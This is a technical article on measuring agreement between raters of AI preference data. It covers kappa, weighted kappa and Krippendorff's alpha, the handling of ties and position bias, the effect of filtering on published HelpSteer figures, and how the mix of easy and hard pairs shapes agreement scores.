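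Reporting direction alone has the same problem as dropping ties. Of 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, the trait "is more offensive" applied to only 70. People chose the more offensive response in about 87% of those, which gives a kappa of 0.74 when p_e is fixed at one half. Without a correction for relevance, offensiveness would rank as the most favoured trait in the dataset, ahead of structured formatting, which applied to 7,082 comparisons.

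Findeis and colleagues multiply kappa by a relevance weight, which gives offensiveness a score of only 0.005 and structured formatting 0.17. With p_e fixed at one half, the product equals the share of all pairs on which the two labels name the same response minus the share on which they name opposite responses. In the worked table that is 0.80 − 0 = 0.80, the same as the kappa with half credit for ties. The two methods differ only when both raters call a tie, which counts as full agreement under half credit and as zero in the product.

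The product still combines the two decisions into one number. A score of 0.17 could come from a trait that applies to 17% of pairs and always matches the preference, or from one that applies to every pair and matches the preference 58.5% of the time. For structured formatting, the published figures imply agreement of about 62% on the 71% of pairs where it applied.

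## Graded preferences and weighted statistics

Some interfaces ask raters which response is better and by how much. A common scale runs from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better), so the sign of a label shows which response the rater preferred and its size shows how strongly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected such labels from three to five annotators per pair, with the signs reversed. It left out 0 to discourage noncommittal answers, though annotators could mark both responses as invalid. MultiPref's annotators could choose a tie or mark a preference as slight or clear, which gives a five-point scale from −2 to +2.

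Nominal kappa and alpha ignore the order of these grades. Raters who choose +2 and +3 count as disagreeing just as much as raters who choose −3 and +3. Weighted statistics fix this, but they rely on the distance between two grades, which doesn't show whether the raters picked different winners.

### Costs for ordered labels

Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the distance between the labels:

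κ_w = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

Weighted kappa calculates expected disagreement from the raters' separate marginals, just as Cohen's kappa calculates p_e. If the raters give a pair the labels x and y, the linear weight is |x − y| and the quadratic weight is (x − y)². Giving every mismatch a weight of 1 produces ordinary kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha already has this form. Its interval distance is the same squared difference, so interval alpha and quadratically weighted kappa differ only in whether they pool the marginals and in the small-sample correction. The ordinal distance instead counts how many labels in the data lie between two grades c and k:

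distance = (labels from c to k, inclusive) − (n_c + n_k)/2

Here n_c and n_k are the numbers of labels with each of the two grades, and alpha uses the square of this distance.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, recommends weighted kappa or ordinal alpha when two raters use an ordered scale, and classes unweighted kappa on such labels as an error. That is good advice for a quality score from 1 to 5, where each step up means higher quality, but on a preference scale, crossing zero also changes which option is preferred.

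### What a change of winner costs

The table shows the cost of five disagreements on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Labels | Winner | Linear | Quadratic | Quadratic by rank, scale without 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +2 | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 and +3 | Same | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| +1 and −1 | Opposite | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| +2 and −1 | Opposite | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| +3 and −3 | Opposite | 6 | 36 | 25 |

Quadratic weights penalize two ratings by the square of their difference, so +1 and −1 (opposite winners, each by a slight margin) get the same penalty of 4 as +1 and +3 (the same winner, by a slight and a large margin). For a reward model trained only on winners, the first two ratings are contradictory labels and the second two are identical.

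The last column results from a default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score*, a common Python function that the HelpSteer2 paper cites. Unless the researcher supplies a list of labels, the function uses only those that occur in the data, and it measures distance by each label's place in the list rather than by its value. When the scale has no 0, the labels −1 and +1 are neighbours in that list. Two annotators who slightly prefer opposite responses are then counted as no further apart than two who rate the same response "slightly better" and "better". Passing the function the full list of labels from −3 to +3, including 0, restores the ordinary distances.

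### Random order and large margins

Swapping the stored order of a pair reverses the sign of its labels without changing their magnitude. If the order is random and raters have no position bias, each rater's average label tends to 0. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor to the 2024 dataset, the average over 40,476 pairs is −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95.

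This simplifies quadratically weighted kappa. Writing E for an average over pairs, the observed cost is

E[(x − y)²] = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

The expected cost has the same form, except that independent labels turn E[xy] into E[x]E[y], which is 0. Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 leaves

κ_w = 2E[xy] / (E[x²] + E[y²])

With labels of only +1 and −1, this statistic again equals 2p_o − 1. When both raters give a pair the same margin m, the pair adds m² to the sum of xy if they agree on the winner and subtracts m² if they disagree. A pair with a margin of 3 therefore counts as much as nine pairs with a margin of 1.

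Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and always agree on the margin. On 90 pairs the margin is 1, and they choose the same winner half the time, as coin flips would. On the other 10 the margin is 3, and they always choose the same winner. They agree on the winner in 45 + 10 = 55 pairs, so 2p_o − 1 is 0.10. In the weighted calculation, the 90 slight preferences cancel out and the 10 large ones contribute 10 × 9 = 90. The total of x² is 90 × 1 + 10 × 9 = 180 for each rater, so

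κ_w = (2 × 90) / (180 + 180) = 0.50

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| 2p_o − 1, winners only | 0.10 |
| Nominal kappa, four labels | 0.24 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.33 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.35 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.50 |
| Interval alpha | 0.50 |

A reader who sees "moderate" agreement of 0.50 wouldn't guess that 90% of the labels contain no shared information about the winner. Even nominal kappa is above 0.10, because agreement on the margin raises it.

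Weighted kappa can also understate how often raters agree on the winner. Suppose two raters choose the same winner on every pair, but one calls every preference slight (1) and the other calls every preference large (3). Then E[xy] = 3, E[x²] = 1 and E[y²] = 9, so κ_w = 6/10 = 0.60. If the 90-and-10 example had 80 slight pairs and 20 large ones, its raters would agree on only 60% of winners but have a higher weighted kappa, 180/260 = 0.69.

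### Distances that depend on the data

Ordinal alpha does not assume equal steps between grades, but its distances depend on label counts. The 90-and-10 example contains 200 labels, of which 90 are +1, 90 are −1, 10 are +3 and 10 are −3. The distance between −1 and +1 is (90 + 90)/2 = 90, and between +1 and +3 it is (90 + 10)/2 = 50. When these distances are squared, a change of winner counts about three times as much as a change of margin, which seems an improvement on the interval distance.

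That result depends on how these raters use the scale. If they had given 90 labels to each of +3 and −3 and 10 to each of +1 and −1, the distance between +1 and −1 would be 10, and the distance between +1 and +3 would be 50. After squaring, a disagreement over which response is slightly better would count 1/25 as much as a disagreement over how much better the same response is.

Storage order also changes the distances. If the file stores the winner first in all 55 pairs where the raters agree, the counts become 135 for +1, 45 for −1 and 20 for +3. The distance from +1 to +3 rises from 50 to 77.5, and the distance from −1 to −3 falls to 22.5, although both describe the difference between a slight and a large preference for one response. Ordinal alpha drops from 0.33 to 0.20. Interval alpha uses fixed distances, but it also drops, from 0.50 to 0.28, because the average label is no longer 0.

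### Published agreement, before and after filtering

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed quadratically weighted kappa on the individual annotations of two datasets, including pairs that earlier releases had left out because annotators disagreed. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data on a scale from −2 to +2, with two students per pair. The table lists their results alongside those for the two HelpSteer preference datasets.

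| Labels | Filter | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref preferences | None | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, difference between two helpfulness scores | None | 0.389 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, graded preferences | None | 0.43 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, graded preferences | Gaps of 3 or 4 grades dropped | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | None | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | Outlying labels and widely spread pairs dropped | 0.843 |
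| HelpSteer2 preferences | The same, and pairs averaging about 0 dropped | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3 preferences | Outlying labels and widely spread pairs dropped | 0.890 |

Unfiltered kappas range from 0.27 to 0.49 and filtered ones from 0.72 to 0.89, so filtering affects kappa more here than the choice of dataset does. The HelpSteer2 team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still spread over more than two grades. Because this filter selects labels that agree, it was almost certain to raise kappa. Wang and colleagues nonetheless take the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 as a sign that removing outliers improves agreement.

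Selection alone can raise weighted kappa close to the published values. Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and each roll a die whose faces are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Their labels fall within two grades of each other in 60 of the 216 outcomes. Weighted kappa on those 60 is 0.83, and it rises to 0.86 after dropping the outcomes whose average rounds to 0. The published values for the same two stages are 0.843 and 0.878. If distances are measured by rank instead, the die-rolling figures are 0.76 and 0.77.

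The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 shows that the HelpSteer2 annotators were not labelling at random, and random labels would fail the filter far more often when a pair has three annotators. The values of 0.843 and 0.878 provide almost no evidence that the labels weren't random. The filter is also weaker than it looks for pairs with five annotators. On a scale without 0, at least three of five labels must share a sign, and any three labels with the same sign lie within two grades of each other. For example, a pair labelled −3, −3, +3, +3 and +3 would pass, and its three remaining labels would agree perfectly.

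The last step for HelpSteer2, which dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average label rounded to 0, also illustrates the problem with changes of winner. The three labels on each pair were within two grades of each other, so their average could round to 0 only if they mixed −1 and +1. Two annotators had therefore chosen one winner and the third had chosen the other, which means that two annotators drawn at random would agree a third of the time. On all the other pairs, the three labels shared a sign, so overall agreement on the winner was about 0.78 + 0.22/3 = 85%. Dropping the 22% left only disagreements about margins, which raised agreement on the winner to 100%, but weighted kappa rose only from 0.843 to 0.878.

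The HelpSteer3 paper compares its score of 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset, which it lists as having 9,125 pairs. But the older paper reports 0.878 only for the 7,118 pairs left after removing those with a preference of 0, and 0.843 for the full set. HelpSteer3's score includes pairs that average 0, so 0.843 is the fairer comparison, and the improvement is larger than the newer paper's table suggests.

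Within HelpSteer3, weighted kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues note that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different vendor, gave hedged judgments more often. Milder labels reduce E[x²] and E[y²], which lowers kappa even if annotators differ by the same number of grades. The published kappas and standard deviations imply an average squared difference between two annotators' labels of about 0.93 for general prompts and 0.91 for multilingual ones, assuming ordinary distances and ignoring the rounding of the averages. The multilingual annotators used the ends of the scale less but don't appear to have disagreed more.

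MultiPref has the lowest kappa, 0.268, and the order in which its responses are stored may be part of the reason. If that figure comes from a file as skewed towards the second response as the one Findeis and colleagues used, storing the responses in random order would have given a higher kappa for the same judgments.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which annotators favoured different responses, excluding those where every preference was slight. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. There were strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. I find these counts more useful than the kappas because they show how often and how firmly annotators contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague prompts and differences of taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than to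 mistakes.

### Agreement on direction and on size

Dsouza and Kovatchev compared labels from language models with labels from people, and summarise their results as moderate correlation on which response is better and low agreement on how much better it is. They took the main set of model labels from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, and counted a bigger gap in perplexity as a bigger preference. Two responses may differ greatly in perplexity for reasons unrelated to their quality. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI judges.

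Between people, Dsouza and Kovatchev found a weighted kappa of 0.40 for direction (A, B or no preference) and 0.43 for the graded labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 and 0.44, respectively. A graded label includes the winner as well as the margin, so these similar values don't show that the students agreed as well on margins as on winners. "Much better" made up 36% of the labels but, because its size of 2 is squared to 4, it contributed about 77% of the expected disagreement. The 0.43 therefore mainly reflects whether one student's strong preferences matched the direction of the other's. To measure agreement on the margin itself, one would compare margins only on pairs where both students chose the same winner.

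Their filter has a similar effect to HelpSteer2's. On a scale from −2 to +2, a gap of three or four grades between two labels always means opposite winners. Dropping those pairs, about 13% of the total, raised kappa to 0.64 for direction and 0.72 for the graded labels. Students still chose opposite winners on about 7% of the remaining pairs, and in all of these the preferences on both sides were slight.

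Margins also depend on how students are asked for them. On another occasion, the same students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev subtracted one rating from the other and compared the difference with the student's own graded preference. Weighted kappa was only 0.54. Two people may therefore disagree over a margin partly because each person's own labels are unstable.

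### The case for weighting

Weighting does account for the size of a disagreement, which agreement on the winner ignores. If two raters call opposite responses "much better", at least one of them may have missed a serious error, or they may want quite different things from the model. If they call opposite responses "slightly better", the choice may hardly matter. Winner agreement counts each case as one disagreement, while quadratic weights give the first a penalty of 36 and the second a penalty of 4.

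Margins can also be useful in training. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that if A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly to B, a reward model can learn that B is better than C without a label for that pair. A developer who trains on margins therefore has a reason to check whether raters agree about them.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using the margin m. The first requires the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected one's by an amount that depends on m. The second multiplies the pair's training loss by m, which is like showing the model that pair m times. With the same base model, the standard method and the first method both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the second scored 92.7.

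The successful version gives a pair with a margin of 3 three times the weight of a slight preference, not nine times. Applying the same weights to the 90-and-10 example gives winner agreement of (45 + 30)/(90 + 30) = 62.5%, or 0.25 after correcting for chance. That is half the quadratically weighted kappa, so the usual statistic would overstate agreement even for a developer who trains this way.

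The benefit also depends on how reliable the stated margins are. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, using each annotator's own "slight" and "clear" labels to measure preference strength. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points over training on winners alone, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.414). When they instead measured strength by how much the four annotators agreed on each pair, accuracy rose by 3.0 points. They suggest that self-reported strength is noisy, and that there were too few pairs with contrasting labels to learn from. HelpSteer2's margins may have helped more because each one averages up to three similar labels. A statistic that squares individual margins gives the most weight to what may be the least reliable part of the label.

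A researcher could keep the weights and add a penalty for disagreement about the winner. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* accepts user-defined distance functions, so the researcher could set the distance to (x − y)² plus a constant c whenever the signs differ. In the 90-and-10 example, alpha is about 0.50 when c is 0 and 0.25 when c is 12, and it approaches 0.10 as c grows. The labels don't determine the right value of c. Reporting winner agreement separately for each margin avoids having to choose one. In this example, winner agreement is 50% for slight preferences and 100% for large ones.

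## Near-identical responses and the mix of items

Many preference pairs have no clear winner, so even careful raters will disagree about them. Developers often have one model answer a prompt twice, or compare a model with its previous version, and the two responses may differ in little more than wording.

Suppose each rater independently prefers response A with probability p. Two raters both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

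p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

Agreement is 0.50 when p is 0.5, 0.58 when p is 0.7, and 0.82 when p is 0.9. It stays close to one half until the preference is quite lopsided.

The Bradley-Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, links p to a gap in quality. It gives each response a strength s and sets

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal strengths give p = 0.5, and each one-unit increase in the difference in strength multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger response by about 2.7. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, using the model's scores as strengths. If storage order is random and raters have no position bias, chance agreement is one half, and kappa for pairs with a given p is (2p − 1)².

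| Gap in strength | p | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.81 |

For small gaps, kappa is roughly a quarter of the gap squared, so halving the gap cuts kappa to about a quarter of its value.

### Easy and hard pairs in one file

Suppose that raters can't tell the responses apart on a share q of the pairs and always agree on the rest. They agree on half of the indistinguishable pairs by luck, so p_o = 1 − q/2. As in the earlier example of raters who flip coins when unsure, kappa under random order equals the share of pairs on which they know the answer:

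κ = 1 − q

| Indistinguishable pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.70 | Substantial |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.40 | Fair |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | Slight |

The same raters, working equally carefully, have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 on one sample of pairs and 0.40 on another. The 0.40 accurately describes the second sample, where 60% of the labels are random, and this matters to anyone training a reward model on them. But it does not measure how well the raters work. A project that accepts only raters who score above 0.61 would hire or dismiss these raters depending on how it sampled the pairs.

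The translation study by Läubli and colleagues allows a rough check with real raters, who rarely missed a scrambled translation. Läubli and colleagues note that kappas for translation rankings are usually around 0.3, and they attribute their own lower values partly to the high quality of the machine translations. The raters who compared whole documents for adequacy had a kappa of 0.13. Their kappa would have been about 0.54 if the agreement calculation had included one scrambled pair for every real one and they had agreed on all the scrambled pairs.

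Real pairs don't fall neatly into two types. If each pair has its own p, kappa under random order is the average of (2p − 1)² over all pairs. This average is again the intraclass correlation. When A counts as +1 and B as −1, the labels have a variance of 1, and the average of (2p − 1)² is the part of that variance that comes from differences between pairs. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that several kappa-type estimators are equivalent in large samples under Kraemer's 1979 model, in which every item has its own probability of receiving a given label. Kappa therefore inherently depends on how varied the items are.

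Very different mixes of pairs can produce the same average agreement. A kappa of 0.15 could mean that 15% of pairs are clear and the rest are coin flips, or that preferences split about 70 to 30 on every pair. Five labels per pair can distinguish these cases, but two can't. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare images from four image generators. The designers were in two groups of five, and each designer compared all six pairs of images for every prompt on criteria such as typography or colour harmony. Across the nine criteria, two designers agreed on about 57.6% of pairs, which gives 2p_o − 1 = 0.15. The last three columns of the table below are calculated.

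| Vote of five designers | Observed | Every pair leans about 70 to 30 | 15% clear, 85% coin flips | All coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% | 62.5% |

The observed votes are much closer to a weak lean on every pair than to a mixture of clear pairs and coin flips. Taking κ = 1 − q literally would mean concluding that the designers could see no difference in 85% of the pairs, but these votes contradict that conclusion.

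Close votes also limit how well any judge can do. Zhu and colleagues report that none of nine existing AI judges and scoring models matched the designers' majority on more than 54.3% of pairs, compared with 74.1% for a single designer. But their formula counts the single designer's own vote towards the majority, so designers would score 69% even if all five flipped coins. Comparing each designer with the other four, with half credit for a 2–2 split, yields about 60%. The AI judges still fall short, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

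### Guessing on only some items

Kappa applies one chance-agreement rate to the whole file. In the 30% mixture, the raters agree by chance on only 15% of pairs, yet p_e is 50%. Kappa still equals 1 − q only because the labels on the hard pairs split in the same proportions as the labels overall, which isn't the case under position bias.

The premise behind Gwet's AC1, that only an agreement involving a guess is due to chance, suits preference data well. In the mixture such agreements make up q/2 of the pairs, so a coefficient true to the premise would be

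(1 − q/2 − q/2) / (1 − q/2) = (1 − q) / (1 − q/2)

That is 0.82 when 30% of pairs are indistinguishable and 0.57 when 60% are. AC1 itself doesn't reach these values, because in a balanced file it equals kappa.

The statistician Mikel Aickin had put the distinction between easy and hard items into a formal model in 1990. In his model, raters agree "for cause" on a share α of the items and label the others independently, each with their own guessing probabilities. Then

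p_o = α + (1 − α) · g

where g is the probability that two guesses match. Solving for α gives the kappa formula with g in place of p_e, so the correction uses the habits raters have on hard items instead of their overall label frequencies. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a handbook chapter, presents this coefficient and AC1 as two resistant to kappa's paradoxes, and warns against confusing Aickin's alpha with Krippendorff's. Bélisle (2013), in *aickin.alpha*, provides an R function that computes it.

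It is difficult to estimate g from a table that doesn't show which items were hard. Aickin's model assumes that labels on the easy items favor the same response as the guesses, only more strongly. Random storage order breaks that assumption. In the earlier example of position bias, where half the pairs were clear and both raters chose the first response on 80% of the rest, Cohen's kappa was 0.65 instead of 0.50. Aickin's alpha is 0.67, slightly further from 0.50.

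A few pairs with identical responses would measure g directly if the interface forces a choice, because any lean towards the first response on those pairs is habit. In the example, the raters would agree on 68% of them. Using that figure as chance agreement gives (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.50, the correct share. This assumes that people guess the same way when two responses are identical as when they are merely similar.

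Another approach is to model the types of item. *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement* (Agresti, 1992) surveys latent class models, which treat the ratings as coming from a mixture of item clusters, each with its own true rating. For preference data, the clusters could be "A is better", "B is better" and "no difference". These models need more than two labels per pair to be informative, and the designers' votes suggest that three clusters may be too few.

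### Close and distant competitors

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured how well the same people agreed when comparing systems of similar quality and systems further apart. Five experts ranked AI-written reports answering computer science questions. Each task showed three reports from a pool of six systems and took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked every set, and an AI judge scored the same reports. Hwang and colleagues then recomputed agreement for subsets of the systems.

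| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between AI judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest-ranked | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three highest-ranked | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Highest, middle and lowest | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Highest and lowest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The AI judge looks poor or excellent depending on which systems it compares. The two highest-ranked systems are also closely related. One is a small model fine-tuned on questions and answers from a live service, and that service belongs to the same family as the other system.

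The 18-point difference among the experts could be due to chance. The 600 comparisons cover 15 possible pairings of systems, or about 40 per pairing, so the difference has a margin of error of about 21 points. The 40-point difference for the AI judge is too large for chance to explain.

Ties also complicate agreement because the study counts a disagreement whenever one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these cases raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were over whether a difference was large enough to matter.

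For easy comparisons, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports 95% agreement, which it attributes to the often substantial quality gap between the options. Researchers can also widen the range of items deliberately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's ratings of AI behaviour with AI judges' ratings on 300 samples, drawn evenly from low, middle and high judge scores. The paper warns that this wider range helps agreement and that the results apply only to this subset.

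Small gaps between paired responses may also explain a result from Broukhim and colleagues. They had one group read 100 pairs of chatbot responses and another group listen to them, with about nine people rating each response. The average ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the two groups preferred the same response on only 53 pairs. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that listening changes preferences differently for different prompts. But the reliability figures cover ratings of all 200 responses, and much of the variation in those ratings may be between prompts rather than between the two responses in a pair. Agreement rose when they kept only pairs with larger rating gaps, which fits either explanation. Comparing the preferred responses of two halves of the reading group would show how much disagreement arises without a change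 of medium.

Kappas from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 AI judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench but between 0.271 and 0.875 on JudgeBench. Four of the judges show why no simple conversion between the two is possible:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (moderate) | 0.875 (almost perfect) |
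| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (moderate) | 0.715 (substantial) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (moderate) | 0.545 (moderate) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (moderate) | 0.283 (fair) |

These benchmarks differ in more than their mix of easy and hard pairs. MT-Bench allows ties, which lower its kappas but don't explain the narrow range of those kappas. Exact match, which excludes pairs that people called ties, ranges from 0.788 to 0.851 on MT-Bench and from 0.645 to 0.964 on JudgeBench. After the conversion 2p_o − 1, the range on JudgeBench is still about five times as wide as on MT-Bench.

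The kind of label probably matters more. JudgeBench labels record which answer is objectively correct, so a judge that can solve the problem always matches the label, while one that can't has to guess. MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred. Because people disagree, a judge that always picks the majority's choice still misses some labels, which limits the scores of even the best judges. Norman and colleagues likewise conclude that preference labels understate real differences among strong judges.

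### Three sources of low agreement

Raters may disagree because they can't see a difference, because each rater's answer changes from one occasion to the next, or because they have stable but different values. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, two raters drawn at random agree half the time, as they would if everyone flipped a coin.

Asking the same rater again distinguishes these two cases. In the divided group, each rater repeats their answer every time, while coin flippers repeat it half the time. More generally, let p_r be the probability that rater r chooses A on a given pair. The rate at which raters agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which they agree with each other by

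2 × Var(p_r)

where Var(p_r) is the variance of that probability across raters. A gap of zero means that raters don't differ in any lasting way on that pair, however often they disagree. As with AI judges, researchers should reverse the display order for the repeat, so that position bias doesn't pass for stability.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes such repeats. Its annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again in reverse order. For similarity of meaning, they gave the same rating on 19 of 24 repeats, although ordinal alpha between annotators was only 0.329. For similarity of form, they gave the same rating on 18 of 24, and alpha was 0.606. This suggests that annotators had steady but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. The evidence is weak, because there were only 24 repeats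 and exact repetition isn't on the same scale as alpha. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and annotators gave the maximum rating in all 16 such judgments in the first round.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that unstable answers are common in preference data. Drawing on survey research, they distinguish genuine preferences from "non-attitudes", where people answer without having an opinion, and from preferences people construct on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave an 87 and later a 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

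Among 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same annotator had scored, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 of these in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. Because these cases were selected for being inconsistent, the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in the dataset. The classification also relied on content. For example, inconsistent scores for a bland greeting counted as a non-attitude because such a greeting offers no plausible basis for a preference.

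The instability may be smaller for pairwise labels, because an annotator who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day still ranks two responses in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear quality difference often reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

Repeated labels can't separate people who see no difference between two responses from people who see one but weigh it differently each time, because both groups' choices look random on a single pair. Collecting more labels may reveal a lean towards one response if there is a real difference. Repeats also can't show why annotators consistently disagree. If one annotator reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as emotionally supportive, both will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this kind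 of disagreement calls for clearer instructions, whereas a real difference in values may call for a model that adapts to its users.

Hwang and colleagues found signs that their experts applied different standards. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Each expert rated only about ten questions in this part of the study, so the individual profiles are rough.

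Zhu and colleagues looked for groups of designers with opposed tastes by counting voting cycles, in which the majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. If five people ranked four images at random, their votes would produce a cycle on about 21% of prompts. The designers' rates were between 6% and 15%, significantly below chance on four of the nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order with individual noise, and do not split into opposed groups.

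That conclusion is too strong, because the test can't detect two factions. With five designers, one faction always has at least three members, and if they share a consistent order, they win every vote and no cycle can occur. The agreement between individual designers is better evidence. In one group, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria, and in the other, one designer was in that pair on three of four criteria. This looks more like one outlier in each group than two factions, though it would take repeated labels to tell whether the outliers have unusual tastes or are inconsistent.

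### Comparisons that share a prompt

Confidence intervals for agreement usually treat every comparison as independent. Comparisons from the same prompt are not independent, because a vague prompt can make all of its pairs hard to judge, and a weak response can make several of them easy. When designers rank four images, their ranking also determines all six pairwise comparisons, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

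If each prompt has m comparisons with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose a study has 600 comparisons from 100 prompts and a raw agreement of 0.60. The usual formula gives kappa a margin of error of ±0.08. If ρ is 0.2, the variance doubles and the margin grows to ±0.11, so an apparent difference between two groups of raters may no longer be statistically significant.

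Resampling whole prompts accounts for this dependence. In *PairPref*, annotators judged whether a remembered preference applied in each of two related situations. The paper similarly resampled the 200 pairs 5,000 times, keeping each pair together, and obtained an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 around a kappa of 0.985. Treating the 400 judgments as independent would have given nearly the same interval, since the annotators disagreed on only three of them. The difference should be larger in files where disagreements cluster on certain prompts.

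Resampling the prompts still treats the raters as fixed. Each designer in Zhu and colleagues' study belongs to four of the ten pairs in their group, so replacing the outlier could noticeably change average agreement, however many prompts the study used.

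## What practitioners report instead

Many preference papers report raw agreement without correcting for chance. Readers can interpret that figure if the paper also states how much agreement to expect from guessing, how it treated ties, and how precise the figure is. Some papers also break agreement down by how different the responses are, or compare an AI judge with a person doing the same task.

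### Raw agreement with a stated floor

The floor is the agreement expected from a rater who guesses. It is 50% for a choice between two responses in random order, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes when comparing labelers' choices with researchers' choices. The floor is lower when there are more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with hired labelers on 46% of summarization queries, compared with 25% expected from guessing, which implies four options. Rescaling so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.28, equivalent to 64% agreement on a two-way choice.

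Ties also change the agreement rate expected by chance. The 2020 summarization study excluded comparisons where either rater was indifferent, which keeps that rate at 50%. A paper that does this should also report how often ties occurred.

When some questions have more raters than others, a paper needs to explain how it averages agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* defines agreement as the probability that two different raters, chosen at random, agree on a randomly chosen question. This definition weights every question equally, whereas pooling all pairs of raters would give a question with six raters 15 times the weight of a question with two.

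Most of the older agreement figures lie between 60% and 80%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. OpenAI had screened only the first group, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labelers were chosen more carefully. Broukhim and colleagues list 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot responses, the kind of data Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

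The question raters are asked can affect agreement as much as who the raters are. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found much higher agreement on harmlessness than on helpfulness.

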